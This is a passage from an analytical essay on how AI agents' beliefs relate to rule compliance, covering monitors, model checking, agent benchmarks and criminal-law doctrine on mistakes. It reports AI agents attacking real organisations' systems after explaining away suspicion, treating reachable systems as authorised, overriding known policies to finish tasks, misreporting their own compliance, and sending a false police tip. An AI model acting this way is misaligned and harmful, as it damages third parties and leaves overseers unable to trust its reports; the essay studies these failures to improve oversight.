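Mythos 5 gave two reasons for concluding that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that had certified the identity of the sites it was connecting to, and the systems showed a date in 2026. Both are bad evidence. The certifying organisations were genuine, and a model can easily fail to recognise genuine ones. The run took place in 2026, so a real system would show that year, and a simulation might too.

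The models' starting belief was reasonable, however. Only about 1 in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed got into a real organisation's systems. Suppose attacking a real organisation is 1,000 times as harmful as giving up the exercise. If the chance of a real target is 1 in 23,500, the expected harm of carrying on is about 4% of the harm of giving up, so the model may begin.

If the model then notices something that is 1,000 times more probable on a real system than in a simulation, the odds of a real target rise to 1 to 23.5, a probability of about 0.04. Carrying on now has an expected loss of about 41, so the model should stop, even though it is still 96 percent sure that the target is simulated. As with the cyclist rule, being unable to rule out a real target has to be enough to make the model stop.

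Few observations do much to distinguish a simulation from the real world. Anthropic points out that designers often put realistic details into simulated exercises, so a convincing company website is almost as likely to appear in a simulation as outside one. A machine in an unrelated cloud account is much better evidence that the environment is real, because a designer would have little reason to put part of an exercise there. Engineers can list such signs before the test, when nobody has anything to gain from explaining them away.

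A rule that requires the agent to stop when it is suspicious has the same problem as the earlier belief-triggered rules, because the agent can escape it by concluding that everything is fine. Mythos 5 raised the right suspicion, then dismissed it in the same chain of reasoning it was using to pursue the flag. The remedy is to make the suspicion hard to clear. Once the model writes that a target may be real, the software around it could block further outgoing steps until the suspicion has been reviewed by a person, or by a separate model that is given the evidence but not the task. This will interrupt some harmless runs, but that matters little in a test that somebody can restart.

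The agent should also report that it has stopped. If it breaks in, realises its mistake and stops without telling anyone, the owner is left with a weakness that nobody is repairing. Anthropic discovered the three incidents in late July by reading transcripts, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

### Who can give permission

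The agent in Michigan could tell the car something about the bus's signals, but could not give it permission to pass. Under the Texas statute, the bus driver can give that permission by waving the car on, which ends the duty to wait even if the lights are still flashing.

Software should therefore weigh a statement of fact by the speaker's reliability, as in the calculation above, but for a permission it has to check whether the speaker has the authority to give it. However well a remote adviser can see, they have no authority over a Texas traffic duty, so even "Yes, the signals are on, but go ahead" would not make the pass lawful.

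The car also has to identify who is waving, and to whom. A wave from a parent on the kerb doesn't permit the car to pass, and the bus driver may be waving to a student. If the car can't reliably recognise when the driver is waving it on, its designers can leave out the exception for the driver's signal. The car will then sometimes wait when it could lawfully have gone, but it can still go when the bus moves off or turns off its stop signal.

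Anthropic and Irregular could permit attacks on the machines they had set up for the evaluations, but not on another company's systems, whatever the prompt said. Opus 4.7 reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise, but only someone with authority over that company's systems could have made this true. Security Affairs reports that an older model concluded that a system was authorised because the model could reach it from the test network. That is a poor inference, since most systems on the internet are reachable and hardly any of their owners have agreed to an attack.

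Testers can list in advance the machines whose owners have consented. Software outside the model should check each destination against the list and hold any connection to a machine that isn't on it. If the model then asks a tester about a machine, a useful reply is that the owner has agreed and the machine is now on the list. "It's probably fine" is only the tester's opinion. If nobody replies, the machine stays off the list.

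## Testing and monitoring compliance in fact

Asking an agent whether it has broken a rule is the simplest way to find out, but an honest agent reports only the acts it believes broke a rule, so its report omits every violation that came from a false belief. This invented tally of 1,000 acts shows how many violations such a report can miss.

| | Lawful in fact | Unlawful in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
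| **Believed permitted** | 940 | 40 | 980 |
| **Believed forbidden** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 945 | 55 | 1,000 |

The agent reports 20 violations, but 5 of those acts were lawful. It actually committed 55 violations, and 40 of them (73 percent) are missing from the report. The tally is based on the assumption that the agent reports everything it believes, so making it more honest would not change these numbers.

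An auditor who follows up only the reported acts can find at most 15 of the 55 violations. If she instead checks a random 100 of the 980 acts that the agent believed were permitted, she will find about four violations on average, with about a 1 percent chance of finding none.

Agents' own reports can be an unreliable guide to whether they complied. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on office work in *Unfinished-Bench* and found that the agents' final reports often did not disclose a violation. *LiveMACE* (2026) compares what trading agents write about their own compliance with the verdict of a program that checks their portfolios. One agent reported that two cryptocurrency holdings had broken the concentration limit, at 15.10 and 15.43 percent, but the portfolio contained no such breach. Another, DeepSeek-V3.2, kept every rule for a whole round without citing any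 of them. Someone relying on the agents' remarks would have wrongly concluded that the first had broken the limit, and could not have told whether the second had complied.

### A test procedure

To find the violations that the agent doesn't know about, a tester needs a source of facts other than the agent. On a test track, for example, she can put a dummy cyclist beside the car herself. The test then goes as follows:

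1. Fix the facts and the rules in force, and write down which acts they permit before the agent starts.
2. Change one thing that the agent sees or has been told, and leave everything else alone.
3. Ask the agent what the rule is, whether it applies here, and whether the act is permitted.
4. Record the act separately, using logs or sensors that the agent does not control.
5. Score the act against the facts, then compare the score with the agent's answers.

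The questions in step 3 can spoil the test, since asking about cyclists may remind the agent to look for one. If the agent is software, the tester can copy its state just before the decision, question the copy and let the original act. Otherwise, she can question the agent in a random half of the runs and check whether it acts differently in those runs.

For the cyclist rule, the tester could run these six tests, in all of which the car would save time by moving right.

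| Test | What the car faces | Moving right is | Likely fault if the car gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | It sees the cyclist and has the rule | Forbidden | Disregard of the rule, or an error in applying it |
| False fact | Its camera feed shows a signpost in place of the cyclist | Forbidden | Reliance on one sensor |
| Missing fact | A van blocks its view of the cyclist | Forbidden | Treating "unknown" as "nobody there" |
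| Outdated rule | Its rule base is an old edition without the cyclist rule | Forbidden | No check of the edition's date |
| Unlisted exception | The lane is empty, but a police sign closes it, and the rule base omits such signs | Forbidden | Treating an unlisted case as permitted |
| Lawful move | The lane is empty and open | Permitted | Excessive caution |

The tests for a false fact, a missing fact and an outdated rule each change one thing from the test where nothing is hidden, and the test for an unlisted exception changes one thing from the test of the lawful move. The tester also has to confirm that each change produced the belief she intended. If the car detects the cyclist by radar despite the altered camera feed, it holds no false belief, and the tester learns nothing about how it acts on one.

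If a compliance test has no cases where moving is lawful, a car that never moves will get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues saw this problem with gpt-oss-20b, which often used none of the work tools, so some of its apparent compliance was a failure to do the task. They could detect this because they had included tasks that allowed the act forbidden in other tasks.

The answers from step 3 help to explain a violation. An agent that misstates the rule doesn't know it. An agent that states the rule correctly but says it doesn't apply is wrong about the facts or has misclassified them. An agent that says the act is forbidden and does it anyway has disregarded the rule.

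*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) uses a similar fourfold count to test whether models correctly identify when a task needs an external tool and whether they then use one. Its summary figure is the share of cases in which the model's belief is right but its action is wrong, minus the share in which the belief is wrong but the action is right. The figure was 42.58 points for one Qwen model and 1.96 for the version that reasons before answering. The same subtraction applied to the tally gives 15 − 5 = 10 acts in 1,000, or 1 point, and leaves out the 40 acts in which both belief and conduct were wrong. Anyone testing compliance with norms should therefore publish all four counts.

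Even an agent that knows a rule and tries to follow it can fail. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) put the rule for a correct decision into the prompts of three poker-playing models, but none of them followed it reliably. Claude Haiku had difficulty applying the rule, while DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied it but used poor estimates of the strength of its hand.

Some violations are unavoidable given what the agent could see. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on 26 weeks of restocking decisions, accounts for this by comparing each agent with a reference program that has only the same limited information. The car's tester could likewise compare the car with a careful human driver who sees only its camera feed. If the driver also moves into the cyclist, improving the camera would help more than improving the planner.

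She also needs enough runs. If a car commits no violations in 100 runs of a test, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Checking every possible run

Model checking covers every run of a mathematical model of the system, whereas a test covers only the runs that somebody carried out. The engineer describes the system as a transition system and, for each norm, writes a formula that is true of exactly the runs that violate it. A program then searches for a run that makes the formula true. If it finds one, it can print the run so that the engineer can see how the violation happens.

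Suppose the car moves right whenever its camera shows a clear lane, and otherwise stays. The engineer wants to know whether it can ever break the prohibition F(r|c).

| On the right | Camera shows | The car | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A clear lane | Moves | No |
| A cyclist | A cyclist | Stays | No |
| Nobody | A cyclist | Stays | No |
| A cyclist | A clear lane | Moves | Yes |

If the engineer assumes in the model that the camera is always right, only the first two rows can occur, and the program reports that the car always complies. If the engineer allows for camera errors, all four rows can occur, and the program finds the violation in the last. The car's software is the same in both cases. Anyone who receives a proof of compliance should therefore ask what was assumed about the agent's sensors and the age of its rule base. A model that includes the probability of each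 camera error is more useful, since the engineer can use it to calculate how often the car will break the rule.

Size is the main practical limit. According to the survey by Alechina, Dastani and Logan in Villata's special issue, the time needed to check norms in the temporal logic CTL is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The model can double in size with each yes-or-no fact it includes. For LTL, another temporal logic, the time taken by the standard practical method also grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

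A designer may also want to know whether an agent can comply whatever the other agents do. The survey describes alternating-time temporal logic, in which the answer depends on whether the agent has a strategy for complying, meaning a plan that assigns a move to every possible history. In the logic's basic form, the strategy may depend on anything that has happened, including events the agent could not observe. In the earlier roadworks example, mud hides which of two lanes is open. "Take the left lane if it is open, otherwise the right" still counts as a strategy, so the program reports that the car can comply, although the car cannot carry it out.

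The remedy is to accept only strategies that choose the same move in situations that look the same to the agent. This makes the problem much harder. Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues note that, depending on the exact setup, it ranges from NP-complete to undecidable (no program can solve every case). They propose checks that need less computation and give a lower and an upper bound on the answer. If the lower bound is "yes", the agent can comply, and if the upper bound is "no", it cannot. Otherwise, the checks are inconclusive.

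Nobody has a model of this kind for what goes on inside a large language model. An engineer can still treat the language model as free to choose any act its tools allow, and check whether the surrounding software blocks every violation. This can prove that the software prevents violations, but it doesn't show how the language model would behave without it.

Programs can also check a run while it is still going on. The survey describes a method with three verdicts. The norm is satisfied if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, violated if none does, and otherwise the check is inconclusive. For "Never hit a cyclist", the check is inconclusive as long as the car has not hit one but still could. For "Report every collision at some time", the program can never declare a violation, because a car that has not yet reported a collision may still do so. If the norm sets a deadline of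 one hour, the program can declare a violation once an hour has passed without a report.

### Monitors that cannot see everything

Outside a simulator, someone has to observe what the agent did, and the observer's information is also incomplete. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) represent a monitor by the set of runs it treats as possible after its observations. The monitor detects a violation if all of those runs violate the norm, and compliance if all of them comply. If some violate the norm and others comply, it reaches no verdict.

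Suppose a roadside camera records the car but not the cyclist. When the car moves right, the footage is consistent with both a run with a cyclist and a run without one, so it can't show whether there was a violation. Footage from a second camera that records only a cyclist in the lane can't show this either. Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs consistent with what every monitor recorded, which allows the two cameras together to detect the violation.

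In their example of a missed violation, two cars meet at a bottleneck. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be in the bottleneck together. The monitor checks only whether the car from the left ever gets through before the other. If both cars enter together and leave together, they break the norm, but the monitor misses it because neither got through first.

A false alarm needs a different kind of fault. If a monitor's set always includes what actually happened, the monitor cannot raise one, because when every run in the set is a violation, the actual run is a violation too. Bulling and colleagues mention a noisy camera as a monitor without this property. For example, a camera that mistakes a litter bin for a cyclist will record a violation when the car moves into an empty lane. More cameras reduce missed violations, but a noisy one added to the others can create false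 alarms. (Readers of the paper should note that it calls a false alarm a "false negative", the reverse of normal usage.)

When better monitoring is too expensive or impossible, the designer can change the norm that the monitor enforces. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, show how to do this without punishing any agent unfairly. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, and the speed camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70. The best norm for this camera forbids 80. Every car that breaks this norm also breaks the original limit, but a car at 70 breaks the original limit undetected.

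Their general method replaces each part of a norm with something the monitor can check. Let c⁻ mean that the monitor can be sure of c, and c⁺ that it cannot rule c out. Then:

- A prohibition that starts with c, forbids φ and ends with d becomes one that starts with c⁻, forbids φ⁻ and ends with d⁺.
- An obligation that starts with c and requires φ by d becomes one that starts with c⁻ and requires φ⁺ by d⁻.

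Alechina and colleagues prove that any other norm that the monitor can check and that punishes nobody unfairly misses at least as many violations. The calculation can take exponential time, but the designer does it only once, when setting up the system.

For the cyclist rule, the method gives a monitor that records a violation only if it is sure a cyclist was there. The car's own instruction, F(r|M c), forbids it to move if a cyclist might be there. The difference makes sense because uncertainty is a reason both to withhold punishment and to keep the car still. If a designer copies the monitor's version of the rule into the car, the car will recklessly move unless it is sure a cyclist is there.

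The approximated norm also changes what agents have reason to do. Alechina and colleagues note that a norm-aware agent needs to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. Under the approximated norm, an agent that cares only about fines will drive at 70, and an auditor who counts only breaches of that norm will report full compliance. The proof also assumes that the monitor is right about whatever it can check. If the camera reads 80 when a car is doing 60, the driver can be fined even under the weaker norm.

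Testers of language-model agents narrow rules similarly. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules for contributors from the documentation of 12 open-source software projects. Only 989 concerned something a program could inspect, and after further filtering they wrote automatic checkers for 823. Two reviewers accepted 87.2 percent of a sample of 150 checkers, so some checkers may miss violations or raise false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) likewise covers only policies with objective criteria. It also makes more facts checkable. In one benchmark, it added a tool that records the user's permission as structured data, so the monitor does not have to interpret a conversation.

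Checking which tools an agent used is rarely enough. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that an agent can break a policy with a tool it is allowed to use, depending on the arguments it passes to the tool, the resources involved and the circumstances. For example, an assistant may be allowed to open patient records, but not those of a patient who has withdrawn consent. Every violation in the paper's test set uses a permitted tool, so a monitor with only a list of forbidden tools would detect none of them. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) provides about 60,000 examples for testing monitors. In part of its evaluation, the monitor receives only the start of a run, which suits monitors that have to intervene before the agent finishes.

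A monitor can also infer actions it did not observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) proposes this approach and reports that it significantly increases the number of violations and fulfilments detected. For example, if a monitor sees a car at one end of a closed street and later at the other, it can safely infer that the car drove down the street, and so justify a fine, only if no other route would have got the car there in time.

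A monitor built into the agent has the same problem as self-reports. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes AORTA, a module that lets agents detect violations automatically once they become aware of the violating state. An agent that never becomes aware of the cyclist therefore detects no violation. An outside monitor that relies on the car's camera feed has the same weakness, and would probably find the 15 violations in the tally that the agent already knew about and miss most of the other 40.

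Even a fairly accurate monitor needs somebody to review its alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of lawful acts. If 56 of 1,000 acts were violations, it would raise about 69 alarms, 19 of them false. If violations were ten times rarer, it would raise about 25 alarms, 20 of them false, and an operator who fined agents automatically would punish mostly lawful acts.

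### Benchmarks for language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many tests of whether language-model agents follow written policies. Most count violations, but fewer show whether the agent knew the rule.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark goes furthest in this direction. Each of its 97 scenarios sets an ordinary office task that the agent cannot complete without breaking a rule. For example, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The user has left and nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent can comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back. A program scores each run from the tool logs and the server's final state, not from what the agent wrote.

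One study tested 12 open models in 13,968 runs. In one version of each task, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and in another, the user states it in the instruction. The study also ran each task with and without "persistence", in which the software tells the agent not to stop until the work is done and, if it stops early, sends it back to work up to six times.

| Where the rule is | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
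|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke the document rules in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b broke them in 89.7 percent. Half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the software had sent the agent back even once, so the opening instruction to finish the job was enough to cause them. An operator should therefore test an agent with the instructions it will have in use.

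Agents that broke the document rules had usually found them first. In 98.3 percent of the 1,016 document-rule violations with persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool. A language-model judge examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common reason agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal.

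This is good evidence that the agents knew the rule, but weaker evidence that they believed they were breaking it. In 52 of the 178 violations the judge examined across both versions, the agent took an exception path, such as an emergency option, after the normal path was blocked. Some of those agents may have thought the exception applied, although at least one noted that the option was for a different purpose and used it anyway. In the document version, the agent also has to work out from its tools which items the rule covers, whereas in the other version the user specifies them. Errors in applying the rule could therefore explain part of the gap between the two versions. The judge saw only violations from tasks where the same model had complied without persistence, so these findings may not apply to models that break a rule with or without it.

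Dang and colleagues separate failure to find the rules from other causes of violations. They gave four models 500 programming tasks, using two sets of agent software. In one setting, they told the agents where to find the project's policies and to read them first. The agents violated 43.1 percent of the applicable policies, even though most of their code worked, and they searched for the policies in only 28.9 percent of runs. In the other setting, the agents had all the rules in a single file. Compliance rose by an average of 8.75 percentage points, which would still leave about a third of the applicable policies violated.

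Ignorance therefore seems to explain only part of the problem, though giving an agent a file does not guarantee that it will remember the relevant rule 50 steps later. Some violations may come from following another project's rule. For instance, Django requires an issue number in the message that accompanies a change, while Flask forbids one. About half of the violations occurred before the agents packaged their final work, for example in how they ran the tests, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code would have missed them.

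*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care and release records for patients. The agents read the instructions on consent in 76 percent of runs but often broke them, for example by scheduling care without the patient's permission. Among runs that achieved every required outcome, those with a violation took longer than those without (80 steps against 56), which counts against the idea that agents break the rules to save effort. The agents chose whether to read the instructions, and may have done so more often in difficult cases, where violations were more likely anyway. Comparing runs in which they read the instructions with runs in which they didn't therefore cannot show how much reading helps. Researchers could measure this by showing the instructions to a random half of the agents.

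Another approach measures a model's judgement and its conduct directly. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counts how often open-weight models recognise that something is harmful and help with it anyway. The rate was 4 percent for trafficking and 79 percent for surveillance. This distinguishes ignorance from disregard, but the study tests judgements about harm, and a model can think an act harmful without believing that any rule forbids it.

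*PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench as a test in which agents must follow a written policy when handling requests from customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to make the correct change, so an agent that refuses everything does not score highly. Success depends on the final state of the database and on checks of specified statements. These measures can show that an agent failed, but not whether it misread the policy or ignored it.

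| Benchmark | Does the agent have the rule? | Evidence of what it believed | Ignorance or disregard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, and logs show when it appeared | Its written reasoning, in a sample | Largely rules out ignorance of the rule; disregard and misapplication overlap |
| Dang and colleagues | It must look, or has a file | Whether it searched | Separates failure to find the rules from the rest |
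| *BABA-Bench* | If it opens the instructions | Whether it read them | Partly, without a controlled comparison |
| *Unpredictable Safety* | No written rule | Its rating of the harm | Yes, but for harms |
| τ²-bench | Yes | Not part of the score | No |

The office, programming, patient and customer-service tests use rules written by organisations, so their scores do not show how often agents break the law. An employer can also overlook a badly formatted commit message, whereas a court would not overlook a forged signature.

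A small addition to Lee and colleagues' design would separate disregard from misapplication. Just before the agent changes the protected item, the software could copy the run and ask the copy whether the rule covers this item and whether the change is permitted. If most copies answered that the change is not permitted, better documents would be unlikely to help, and the operator would have to block the change or weaken the instruction to finish. If most answered that it is permitted, the operator could start by making the tools show which items a rule covers.

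## Judging a violation after the event

Once a monitor has established what an agent did, a court, an insurer or the agent's operator has to decide what follows. It helps to ask five questions in this order:

1. Did the act break the rule in fact?
2. Does the rule require a state of mind, and did the actor have it?
3. If the actor was mistaken, was the mistake about the facts or about the law?
4. Was the mistake reasonable?
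5. Who answers for the violation?

An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. If the lane was empty when the car moved right, the car did not break the cyclist rule, whatever it believed. If the rule can be broken without any particular state of mind, breaking it by mistake is still a violation, though a judge may reduce the penalty because of the mistake.

### States of mind

Lawyers call a guilty state of mind *mens rea*. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have borrowed from, defines four levels of it. The table applies them to a human driver who moves right and hits a cyclist.

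| Level | The driver moves right |
|---|---|
| Purposely | In order to hit the cyclist |
| Knowingly | Practically certain that he will hit the cyclist |
| Recklessly | Aware of a serious risk, which he ignores |
| Negligently | Unaware of a serious risk that he should have noticed |

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that every level of culpability except negligence requires a court to find out what was in the defendant's mind. Even for negligence, a court often considers what the defendant knew.

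Under strict liability, a person can be guilty of an offence without knowing of the violation or being careless. In the English case *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain*, pharmacists supplied prescription drugs to customers who had forged their prescriptions. The pharmacists believed the prescriptions were genuine, and nobody accused them of carelessness, but in 1986 the House of Lords held that they had committed the offence. Defenders of strict liability argue that it makes people in risky trades more careful and spares prosecutors from having to prove fault, which is difficult. Critics reply that it also punishes people who could not have avoided the offence by taking reasonable extra care.

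Traffic offences usually work the same way. A driver who passes a school bus with its signals on can't escape conviction by showing that a passenger told him they were off, and a robotaxi company shouldn't escape it because its remote adviser gave the same wrong answer. Someone encoding a statute should therefore look for words such as "knowingly", "intentionally" and "willfully". If there are none, F(r|c) is probably the right form for the rule, though courts sometimes read a mental element into a serious offence that doesn't mention one.

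### Mistakes of fact

Martha Tolson's husband deserted her, and his relatives told her that he had drowned on the way to America. About five years later she remarried, and then he came back. In 1889 an English court quashed her conviction for bigamy because she had honestly and reasonably believed that he was dead.

How reasonable a mistake must be to prevent a conviction depends on the offence. If the offence requires knowledge, even an unreasonable mistake is enough, since a person who foolishly believes that the lane is empty doesn't know that a cyclist is there. If the offence requires only negligence, the mistake must be reasonable.

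A person could try to escape blame that depends on knowledge by taking care not to find out. American courts deal with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact very probably exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A manufacturer that removed a camera because it expected the camera to record violations could meet both requirements, while one that had never considered the matter would meet neither, although it might be negligent.

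### Mistakes of law

Julio Marrero, a guard at a federal prison in Connecticut, carried a loaded pistol into a Manhattan club in 1977. New York required a licence to carry the pistol but exempted peace officers, including guards at penal institutions. The trial judge agreed that the exemption covered Marrero and dismissed the charge. An appeal court reinstated it, reading the exemption as limited to state institutions. In *People v. Marrero* (1987), New York's highest court upheld his conviction, even though the trial judge had shared Marrero's mistake.

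New York had a defence for people who relied on an official statement of the law. The court limited it to statements that actually authorised the act when the person relied on them, such as a statute that a court later struck down, so the defence did not cover someone who had misread the law.

Frank Liparota, who co-owned a sandwich shop in Chicago, had more success. He bought $1,195 worth of food stamps from an undercover agent for $800. The statute punished anyone who knowingly acquired food stamps in a way the law did not authorise. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew his purchase was unauthorised. The justices reasoned that without this requirement, the statute would criminalise people who had no idea they were doing anything wrong, such as a shopper who used the stamps in a shop that illegally charged stamp users more.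 The government didn't have to show that Liparota had read the regulations, and it could use suspicious circumstances, such as a discount and a deal in a back room, to prove what he knew.

The two offences had different definitions. Liparota's offence has the form F(b|K u), where b is the purchase, u means "the purchase is unauthorised", and K means "the buyer knows that". A buyer who doesn't know u hasn't met the condition. The New York offence required only that Marrero knowingly had a loaded pistol, which he did. He did not have to know that he lacked an exemption. A mistake about who owns something can have the same effect as Liparota's mistake. In 1974 an English court quashed the conviction of a tenant who had damaged panels and floorboards he had installed himself. They had become his landlord's property, but he thought they were his, and the offence required an intention to damage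 something belonging to another person.

John Cheek, the airline pilot in *Cheek v. United States* (1991), stopped filing tax returns after attending meetings of a group that claimed wages were not income. The tax offences required him to act "willfully", which the Supreme Court interpreted as intentionally violating a legal duty he knew about. A sincere belief that he owed no tax would therefore be a defence even if unreasonable, although a jury may doubt that anyone sincerely holds a very unreasonable belief. His other belief, that the income tax was unconstitutional, was no defence, because it showed that he knew what the tax code required and disagreed with it. A second jury convicted him at his retrial.

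*Lambert v. California* (1957) is an exception that doesn't depend on the wording of the offence. Los Angeles required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police. Virginia Lambert had lived there for years without knowing about the requirement. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction because her offence consisted only of being in the city, and nothing about that would have prompted her to ask whether she had to register. Justice Felix Frankfurter predicted in dissent that the decision would remain isolated, and courts have applied it narrowly.

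If a car turns right on red because its rule base is outdated, its case is closer to Marrero than to Lambert, since everyone who operates a vehicle knows that traffic rules exist and that they change.

### Should ignorance of the law excuse?

The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that accepting ignorance of the law as an excuse would encourage people to remain ignorant. Earlier in the century, the legal philosopher John Austin had worried that a court could hardly determine who really hadn't known the law. Jerome Hall later argued that if courts acquitted defendants who sincerely misread the law, the law would in effect be whatever each defendant thought it was.

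These arguments are strongest against excusing everyone who didn't know the law. If courts excused only reasonable mistakes, people who had made no effort to learn the law would gain nothing from their ignorance. Juries already decide whether a belief was sincere in cases like Cheek's. The New York court could have excused Marrero while announcing that federal guards were not exempt, so the next guard would have had no excuse.

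Section 17 of Germany's criminal code follows roughly this approach. A person who couldn't have avoided the mistake is not guilty, and one who could have may get a lighter sentence. This seems fairer than New York's rule, but it gives people with money a reason to shop around for a lawyer who will say their plan is legal. The operator of an AI agent could do the same more cheaply by asking several models whether a plan is legal and keeping the most convenient answer. A court that allowed the excuse would need to see all the answers the operator received.

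Philosophers also disagree about whether ignorance of what is morally right excuses wrongdoing. Gideon Rosen argues that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from an earlier blameworthy failure, such as refusing to listen to objections. But he may not have known that this was wrong either, and then we have to look further back. The chain can end only with something he did knowing it was wrong. Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that he did any such thing, so we should rarely be confident in blaming anyone. One of his examples is a slaveholder in the ancient Near East who knew nobody who questioned slavery.

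Elizabeth Harman argues that people can be blameworthy even if their act doesn't trace back to a knowing wrong. She describes a man in the Mafia who sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. Even if he has thought carefully about this, he is to blame for the killings because he doesn't care enough about the people he kills. Someone who puts poison in a guest's coffee, reasonably believing it to be sugar, doesn't lack concern in this way. So on her view factual ignorance can excuse in a way that moral ignorance does not.

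Rosen can reply that it is unfair to blame a person for not caring about something he had no reason to think mattered. The main disagreement is whether that is unfair, and examples are unlikely to settle it, because people who disagree about it also disagree about the Mafia killer. Harman's view fits how courts treat murderers, who can't plead that they thought murder was right. It gives much less support to convicting people like Lambert, since someone can be ignorant of a registration rule without lacking concern for anybody.

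### Law-following AI

These doctrines were made for people and organisations. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter propose that the law also impose duties directly on AI agents, making them "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. In high-stakes settings, especially government, the law would also require developers and users to ensure that their agents are designed to comply with the law.

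Such an agent has to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its principal (the person it acts for) whenever this seems worth the risk of getting caught. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal builds on orthodox agency law, under which employees and other agents have to follow only lawful instructions and remain accountable for their own violations.

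Many offences require a state of mind, so the proposal needs a way to decide whether an AI agent had it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several, which a court could combine:

- **Outward signs.** A court could presume that an agent knows whatever was in its input, and infer its intentions from its instructions and training.
- **The agent's written reasoning.** If the agent wrote that an act would have a certain result, that is evidence that it expected the result. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the absence of guilty thoughts proves little.
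- **Interpretability.** Researchers may eventually be able to tell from a model's internal workings whether it foresaw a result.
- **A different offence.** Legislators could drop the mental element for AI agents, or replace it with an objective test of whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The Pennsylvania offence applies only to a person who knows that he has no information about the crime. The company's staff didn't know the tip existed, so they lacked that knowledge, and the model is not a person. If the offence did apply to the model, a court could presume from its input that it knew it had nothing to report. Ignorance of the statute wouldn't help the model, but mistaking the live form for practice material might, because it would then not have meant to tell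 the police anything.

The objective test would make an AI agent guilty in some cases where a person would not be, because it replaces the requirement of knowledge with a standard close to negligence. That is a strange way to assign blame, but the proposal is mainly about how to design agents. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it can have a guilty mind.

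### When the law is unclear

An agent that must refuse illegal acts needs a way to decide doubtful cases. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide. The prediction must leave out illegitimate ways to win, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon.

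Prediction doesn't work for rules that are unlikely to reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch. It also matters which court the agent predicts. An agent that correctly predicted Marrero's trial judge would have told him he could carry the pistol, but one that correctly predicted the highest court would have told him to leave it at home. Predicting higher courts seems the better policy because they have the last word, though it is harder where they have not yet ruled.

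O'Keefe and colleagues don't think an agent should refuse every act that might be illegal. They leave open how much legal risk it may take, and suggest that this can differ between laws. A designer could apply the expected-cost rule here, weighting the risk by the seriousness of the offence. The agent would then accept a 5 percent chance of breaking a parking rule but not the same chance of committing fraud.

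### Critics and replies

One objection is that an AI system is a tool, and we blame the person who stabs someone, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could detect that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is a good argument for requiring manufacturers to build such knives, but it is less clear why the knife itself should also have the duty.

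Critics at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge worried that making AI agents legal actors would deflect attention from their developers. In the article, O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would have their own obligation to ensure that agents follow the law. Others at the workshop argued that the proposal gave agents too few rights, since a fair trial might require some, such as a right to counsel or to appeal (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept this point but hold that agents could still have far fewer rights than people do.

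Perfect compliance is also a worry, because legislators write some rules expecting that officials will seldom enforce them. Millions of agents that always obeyed would give those rules an effect nobody intended. The proposal can allow for this by letting agents take some legal risk, but somebody then has to decide which laws they may sometimes break. Interpretation also becomes more centralised. If one district judge could change how every agent reads a statute, a single mistaken ruling would do great damage, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

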